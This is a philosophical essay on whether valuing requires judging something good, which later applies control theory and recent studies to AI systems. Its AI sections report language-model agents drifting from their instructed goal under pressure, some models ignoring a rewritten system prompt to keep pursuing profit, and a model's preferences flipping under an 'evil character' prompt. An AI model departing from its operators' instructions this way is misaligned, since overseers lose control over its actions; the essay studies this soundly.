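The "guise of the good" is the thesis that we want things only if they seem good to us. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that it makes the agent "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he regards it or its consequences as desirable. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, sets out the critics' case that people act from malice, hatred, despair and apathy, and that someone can make a cruel remark simply to hurt, knowing that it will not make anything better.

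Augustine's account of stealing pears as a boy, apparently because it was wrong, is an old challenge to the idea that valuing something requires judging it good. Schmid writes in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft* that scholars since Thomas Aquinas have usually thought Augustine does find something good in the theft. Schmid points out that Augustine offers two such explanations, which seem to exclude each other. If we look hard enough, we can probably find some good behind any action, just as a control theorist can always add another loop, but defending the idea from counterexamples in this way leaves it explaining little.

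These objections concern wanting, so they do not show that people can value something without seeing any good in it. The man who makes the cruel remark need not value his victim's pain. If people often want things that do not seem good to them, that strengthens the case for distinguishing wanting from valuing.

Velleman also objects that very small children want things before they have the concept "good", and this objection matters more for valuing. We presumably teach them the concept by training their desires. A two-year-old may love her blanket, look for it when it is missing and be inconsolable while it is in the wash. If she values the blanket, then valuing does not require judging that the thing is good.

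Hawkins (2008) argues in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* that desire presents its object as good without any judgement. Someone can see a stick in water as bent without believing that it is. Likewise, the mother in Watson's example can feel that drowning the child makes sense without believing that it would be good. But the comparison with sight is not enough, because seeing a stick as bent is usually thought to require the concept "bent". Hawkins therefore looks for something simpler than a concept.

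Hawkins draws an analogy with research on infants, who look surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another. They are sensitive to how objects behave before they can think about objects as such. Hawkins suggests that a small child can similarly feel that a response fits a thing, for example that drinking fits juice. When a parent calls the juice good, the word attaches to a feeling the child already has. Later the parent calls broccoli good too, and the child, who dislikes it, starts to learn that there can be reasons she does not feel. Hawkins grants that her evidence comes mostly from what it is like to desire something, and that the theory needs much more empirical work.

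This explains how a toddler could see her blanket as good, but not how valuing differs from wanting. On Hawkins's account, the mother's urge to drown her child also presents its object as good, yet she does not value drowning the child. The difference must lie in her judgement, which contradicts the feeling. So the judgement view is more plausible if it requires only that a thing seem good to someone and that her considered judgements, if she can make them, do not contradict this. The toddler then values her blanket, because she cannot yet make a judgement that would overrule the feeling. The mother, the addict and the man with the yen for paint do not value what they want.

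### From "this is good" to "this is to be pursued"

If valuing involves both an evaluation and a disposition to act, an account of valuing should explain how the first leads to the second. Geoffrey Vickers, a British lawyer and administrator, offered an explanation in *The Art of Judgment* (1965). He accepted the cybernetic idea that people regulate their affairs by comparing what happens with a norm. But the people who run a hospital or a city, unlike a helmsman who is given his course, also have to set their norms. Vickers thought they do so by combining judgements about what is the case with judgements about what matters. These judgements affect each other, since what people care about influences what they notice, which can in turn change what they care about.

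Suppose a town council treats its sewage just enough to keep people from complaining about the smell of the river. Nobody complains, so the control loop has no error to correct. Then a doctor reports that children who swim in the river are falling ill. The councillors judge that it would be good for children to be able to swim there safely, and they set a limit on bacteria in the water. Engineers then measure the bacteria and adjust the treatment, as in any other control loop. But the old loop had no error that could have prompted the new limit. The councillors' judgement supplied a new variable to control and a reference value for it.

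After judging that a safe river would be good, the councillors had to decide several other things before setting the limit, and they might have stopped at any of these points. One was whether the river was their business. It would also be good if a quarrelling couple in the next town made up, but that is not for the council to arrange. The philosopher Alex Gregory distinguishes believing that an action is good in some way from believing that one has a reason to do it. He notes that Velleman, who rejects the guise of the good, seems to accept that we want to do only what we think we have reason to do.

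The councillors also had to believe that they could make a difference, and that the river was worth more than the library they would otherwise have built. Most people could name dozens of good lives they might have led, as a cellist or a surgeon for example, but they have time for only one or two. Some goods, like the air in the council chamber, need no pursuit because nothing threatens them. Others call for a different response. We should usually respond to a great painting by looking at it, and perhaps to a colony of nesting seabirds by staying away.

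Finally, the councillors had to choose a number. Judging that a cleaner river is better than a dirtier one didn't tell them how clean to make it, since a little more money would always make the water a little cleaner. They presumably stopped where the next improvement no longer seemed worth its cost. People can rank possibilities by judging how good they are, but they must still decide which one to set as the reference value.

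Lewis used decision theory to argue against the proposal that a rational person desires a thing just to the extent that she believes it would be good. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replied that everyone can accept a different principle, that the strength of her desire equals the thing's expected goodness. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that a holiday would do her 10 units of good, and thinks an operation has a 50 per cent chance of restoring her sight, which would do her 100. If each would otherwise do nothing for her, the expected goodness of the holiday is 9 and that of the operation is 50. She should therefore want the operation more, even though she is more confident that the holiday would be good. The principle is about what a rational person would want, so it does not predict what the depressed woman will do about her friends.

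### Can a reference value be mistaken?

We often say that a setting is wrong. For example, a ship's autopilot is on the wrong course if it holds 270 degrees when the captain wants to reach a harbour at 280. A reference can also rest on a false belief. Smithies and Weiss recall Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, when it is petrol. In both cases we judge the reference by something else the person wants, and that standard cannot show that one of a person's highest aims is mistaken.

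Another standard is what is good for the organism. If an illness lowered an animal's set point for weight below what it needs to live, the set point would be wrong by this standard. The standard works well for bodily variables but less well for people's aims, since few people would say that a woman who risks her life for a stranger has made a mistake.

Lewis's theory offers a standard that applies even to a person's highest aims. He holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which roughly means having imagined it as fully as possible. A man who has always wanted fame might imagine it in detail, including strangers photographing him at breakfast, and find that he no longer wants to want it. By this standard his old aim was a mistake, though only facts about human psychology make it one. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of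 Value*, explains that such theories treat the favourable attitude as a kind of desire, so the judgement that something is good is inherently connected with desire. This connection still allows for depression, since a woman can believe that she would want to see her friends if she were well and not want to see them now.

A defender of the regulation view should find Lewis's standard attractive, since it tests people's references against those they would have in better conditions. But a gang leader who imagined the rule of the strong in every detail might still want it. Lewis admitted a related problem, that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed. Anyone who thinks the gang leader would still be wrong needs a standard that does not depend on what he or anyone else would want. Anscombe's requirement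 that a wanted thing be seen under a real form of good suggests such a standard, but it provides no way to settle disagreements about which forms are real.

Holding a reference is not enough to meet the right standard, whatever that standard is. The loop equations are true for any value of r, so a system's holding a variable at some level is no evidence that the level is right. Suppose two sisters inherit a house, and one is set on keeping it and the other on selling it. If holding a reference showed that its object ought to come about, the house ought to be both kept and sold. It is plausible that each sister has some reason to get her way, but only because each presumably sees something good in the house or in the money. The radio man holds his reference just as firmly but has no such reason.

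Explaining where a reference signal came from does not justify it. A man's upbringing can explain why he cannot bear the thought of divorce, but he can accept that explanation and still ask whether he should stay married. To answer, he has to appeal to something other than his aversion, such as his wife's happiness or the promise he made.

The judgement view explains how people can discover that their values were wrong, although it cannot guarantee that anybody's values are correct, since judging a thing to be good does not make it good. If the councillors learn that their test missed a dangerous virus, they will say that they made a mistake about the limit, even though the engineers' instruments have shown no error for years, because they set the limit believing it would make the river safe.

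## When does an AI system that pursues a target have values?

The town council's engineers kept the river's bacteria within a limit that the councillors had set because they judged a safe river to be good. With an AI system, it is often unclear what corresponds to that limit, because people use the word "goal" for at least four different things.

| What people call the goal | Where it is | Example | Effect of changing it in the finished system |
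|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | In a controller, where a person put it | 20 degrees on a dial | The controller holds the new value |
| Reward | In the training procedure | A point for each game won | Usually none, because training is over |
| Instruction | In text that a language model reads | "Minimise the fund's carbon emissions" | Behaviour usually changes |
| Learned target | In the trained network, if it has one | Whatever state the network has come to steer towards | Behaviour changes, if researchers can find the target |

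A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. A language-model agent can also use tools, such as a program for buying shares, and receive the results before its next step. Its operators usually put its instruction in a system prompt, which is text placed before the rest of its input.

### Why a reward need not become a reference

In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an animal computes its own reward from its distance to a set point. In most AI training, a separate program computes the reward. The network acts, the program scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the network's connections to make high-scoring actions more likely. The network often doesn't receive the score as an input. After training, engineers can switch off the scoring program and the network will act as before.

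Suppose a network learns a maze game by getting one point each time it reaches the exit. In every training maze, the exit is a green door in the top right corner.

| What the network learned to do | Points in training | Points if the green exit is in the bottom left corner | Points if the exit is red and a green cupboard stands elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the top right corner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
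| Go to the green thing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the exit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks earn full reward in training, so we cannot tell them apart by their reward. A network that had memorised a series of turns for each training maze would also earn full reward, but would have no target. None of these networks has the points as its target.

In perceptual control theory, likewise, the goals that reorganisation produces need not include the vital variables that drive it. *The Road to Wanting*, an online essay from If Anyone Builds It, applies the idea to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes whose feedback loops kept organisms alive in past environments, but the same loops can kill them in a new one. The essay also distinguishes the chess computer Deep Blue from its engineers, who wanted fame and promotion. Deep Blue searched through chess moves without wanting the engineers to become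 famous.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing a reward model with the language model's own values.

A maze experiment suggests how training can give a model tendencies that compete with an instruction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps led towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training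 data to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt also explained what keys and doors were, which may have led the model to treat the key as important.

### References that change while the agent runs

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) describe AI agents as parts of a feedback loop. The agent's goal can be a reference trajectory, a series of reference values over time that the agent generates as it runs. For example, a delivery robot might plan a route to the third floor and use each point on it as the next reference for its position. If it finds the lift out of order, it plans another route, which gives it a new series of references.

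Eslami and Yu call a system autonomous if it runs without outside intervention, even under a fixed rule. They reserve "agency" for the ability to change the rule during operation, and distinguish five levels of it. At the lowest level, a system follows a fixed rule. At higher levels, it can also adjust its own settings, switch between strategies, rearrange its components and, at the top, revise its goals. Eslami and Yu are mainly concerned with stability, since changes that are safe separately can destabilise a loop when they happen together. Being able to revise a goal does not by itself amount to having values, since the landlord's computer could also do this.

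Over a long task, an agent may gradually stop following its original instruction, which is called goal drift. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a failure of homeostasis and proposes two loops to deal with it, based on Ashby's homeostat. A fast loop keeps the agent on its goal by repeating the instruction, maintaining an explicit list of goals and watching for departures. If the departures persist, a slow loop revises the goal or asks a person.

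The comparison with homeostasis is slightly misleading. When a draught cools a room, the temperature changes but the thermostat setting does not. In goal drift, the reference itself loses influence over behaviour. Disturbances can have this effect on a language model because it receives its instruction as text, along with the emails, error messages and search results that accumulate during the task.

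Feedback also doesn't determine whether a target should be active. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem. In his example, a personal assistant detects three things at about the same time: a critical warning from the user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first, but if the messages said that one of the children was on the way to hospital, they should take priority. A designer could add a higher loop to rank the alerts, but someone would have to choose that loop's reference too. Ferreira wants the assistant to weigh what matters in light of its commitments and the user's situation, under an authority that the user can withdraw.

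A reference can arise in training as well as come from a dial or a prompt. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of simple agents on a shared task. Each agent could see only its own state, so it had to inform its partner using seven signals that had no meaning at first. An echo channel let each agent receive the signals it had sent. During training, the agents developed a circuit that detects when the echo differs from the intended signal. The designers supplied the echo, but nobody specified the reference that the agents learned to compare it with. This doesn't show that the agents value being understood, since a thermostat also detects mismatches.

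### Pushing a trading agent off course

To measure goal drift under disturbance, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, they instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then sent the agent news and emails that favoured the other goal, none of which contained an instruction to change goals.

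The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that goes into suitable stocks. If the share falls from 80 per cent to 60, the score is 0.2. All four models drifted. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a simple instruction to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with one to minimise emissions. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift in every model. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

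*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from an older one that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the experiments.

In another of their experiments, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched.

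The instruction set the target for the models that switched, as a dial does for a thermostat, but the record of their own earlier trades apparently had more influence on the others. These other models may only have been continuing a pattern, so it would be hasty to conclude that they had come to value profit. A run like this does not change the network's connections, so a fresh start would remove whatever had favoured profit.

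### Do language models have stable preferences?

A model may also have preferences that no instruction gave it. To look for them, Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

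P = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 unit higher than y, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted the choices of more capable models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

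Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, replied that utilities are easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that real values should extend to new cases. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. A ladder might run from a ban on a minority's worship to complete freedom of worship. If a model prefers a middle version over a new hospital, it should also prefer the better versions over the hospital.

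The researchers compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent, and the highest was 80.1 per cent. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, but reasoning before answering raised the pass rate of the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent.

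The pass rate is an awkward measure because a single odd choice out of 20 can cause a failure, while a model that always chose the hospital, whatever the version, would pass every time. Under a looser test, 77 per cent of comparisons showed a statistically reliable trend along the ladder. So the models seem to have preferences, though these are less orderly than a single ranking suggests.

A perfectly consistent ranking would not prove that a model values anything, since a thermostat that always heats a cold room is also consistent. Consistency is also not necessary for having values, because people with muddled preferences still value things.

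### Changing the signals inside

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for evaluations inside a language model. They distinguish representing ice cream as cold, which describes it, from representing it as good, which evaluates it. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000 and found a pattern in its internal activity that predicted its preferences among new tasks, with a correlation of about .87.

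They then strengthened the pattern for one task and weakened it for the other, which raised the chance that the model would choose the first task to about 99 per cent. Doing the reverse lowered that chance to about 1 per cent. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect.

The pattern also changed with the model's role. Normally it scored harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than matching harmful ones, but when a prompt told it to play an evil character, it scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. A comparison network that encoded only the content of the text did not reverse its scores, so the change probably reflects more than the wording of the tasks.

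This is strong evidence that a language model can contain something that works like an evaluation, since the pattern ranks the options and controls the choice. But the pattern is not obviously a reference signal, because nothing in the experiment shows the model acting to keep it at a particular level. It is also unclear whether the evaluation belongs to the model or to the character it is playing. An actor playing a murderer has to work out which crimes the murderer would enjoy, but the actor doesn't value those crimes himself. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all the characters.

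Other interventions have been less successful. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, and the map placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. About 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the decoded map, though an inaccurate map will make some mistakes look correct by chance. When the researchers altered the activity to match a maze with the goal or the agent elsewhere, the model's moves changed only if they altered every layer at once.

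*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an attempt to redirect an agent's next action using a pattern associated with the intended action. The attempt succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as with a random pattern. According to the paper, the agent's internal representation may still matter, because the experiment covered only some layers and patterns. But the results show that finding information about a target in a network does not establish that the information drives behaviour.

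### Preferring an outcome without working for it

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they ranked far above others. They first had each model choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of different animals or people of different nationalities, and used these choices to rank the outcomes. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers had not used to make them.

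Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. One version used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the two pieces without knowing which version of the prompt each came from.

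| What the researchers compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer" (or translator) against "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own rankings therefore made no detectable difference to their work, although the models could improve it when prompted to. The rankings may not motivate the models at all, or the models may write with the same care whoever benefits, as a good translator does even for clients she dislikes. The models did worse work for harmful causes, which shows that consequences can make some difference.

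Preferences do seem to affect other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, though the results for task performance were mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money.

A system can thus state evaluations that it doesn't act on, at least in some settings. People do this too, like the depressed woman who stays at home, but her distress is a reason to think she means what she says. A language model, however, could have learned to produce the same sentences from human writing without making any judgement.

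### Does agency depend on the observer?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. The observer sets this frame by deciding where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables determine whether it causes its own actions, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without some principle for excluding trivial goals, a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" has the goal of doing so, and a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.

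They are right that behaviour alone doesn't supply the principle. But one frame can suit a given purpose better than another, and once an observer has chosen a frame, the answer may be a matter of fact. If the question is whether a device controls the room's temperature, the observer can tell a working thermostat from a broken one by opening a window.

One good reason to attribute a goal to a system is that it helps predict what the system will do. A chess player who says that the computer "wants" her queen may defend well as a result. An investor deciding whether to trust a trading agent mainly needs to know how it will trade. Neither has to credit the machine with values to make these predictions. Saying that a machine has values is a further claim about its attitude, and the regulation view and the judgement view differ on what would make that claim true.

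### A thermostat, a chess program and a trading agent

The thermostat in *The Road to Wanting* turns on the heating below 70°F (21°C) and the air conditioning above 74°F (23°C). The essay calls this behaviour "wantlike", but notes that the device doesn't predict consequences, search for actions or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will keep heating the house indefinitely. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) denies that a thermostat has even "functional agency", because it can't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Feedback lets it compensate for a weak heater, but if someone swapped the wires so that the heating signal started the air conditioner, it would keep cooling a cold house.

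On the simplest regulation view, the thermostat values a temperature between 70 and 74°F. It has no values if valuing also requires integration with feeling and thought, or if the judgement view is right.

A chess program trained by playing against itself is a harder case. Suppose its training reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After training, it scores positions, searches through possible moves and chooses the one that leads to the best score. Whatever its opponent does, it looks for another way to win. Ferreira classes such a game-playing agent as autonomous because it doesn't act on anyone's behalf.

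The program values winning if flexible pursuit of a result is enough for valuing, but presumably not if valuing requires integration with feeling. The scores matter on the judgement view, because rating one position above another looks like judging it to be better. But the scores only measure how useful a position is for winning, and nothing in the program assesses whether winning is worthwhile. If the engineers had reversed the reward before training, they might have produced a program just as skilful at losing, with nothing in it that would register a mistake.

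Suppose a language-model agent manages a fund under an instruction to minimise emissions. It resists every email about profits and sells oil shares whenever new ones appear in the portfolio. On the simplest regulation view, the agent values low emissions for as long as the instruction stands. If its operators replace the instruction and it starts buying oil, its values have changed as easily as a thermostat's setting. A defender of the regulation view could instead say that the agent was only serving its operators' purpose, as Jonas said of the torpedo. The defender would then have to look for the agent's values in whatever stayed the same under both instructions, such as a learned target.

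Unlike the chess program, this agent can write that lower emissions are good, give reasons and answer objections. On the judgement view, what matters is whether the agent judges anything when it does this. The evidence is mixed. Gemma's internal evaluations control its choices, which is part of what we would expect of a judgement, but they reverse when a prompt gives Gemma a different character. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked outcomes consistently but did not work harder for the ones they preferred.

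A better test would start with something the agent favours without being told to. Researchers could check whether it still favoured that thing in different roles and gave up other things to protect it. They could then give the agent a good argument against its view and, separately, a bad argument of the same length and tone. If only the good argument changed what the agent said, and what it gave up changed to match, it would be harder to deny that the agent had made a judgement.
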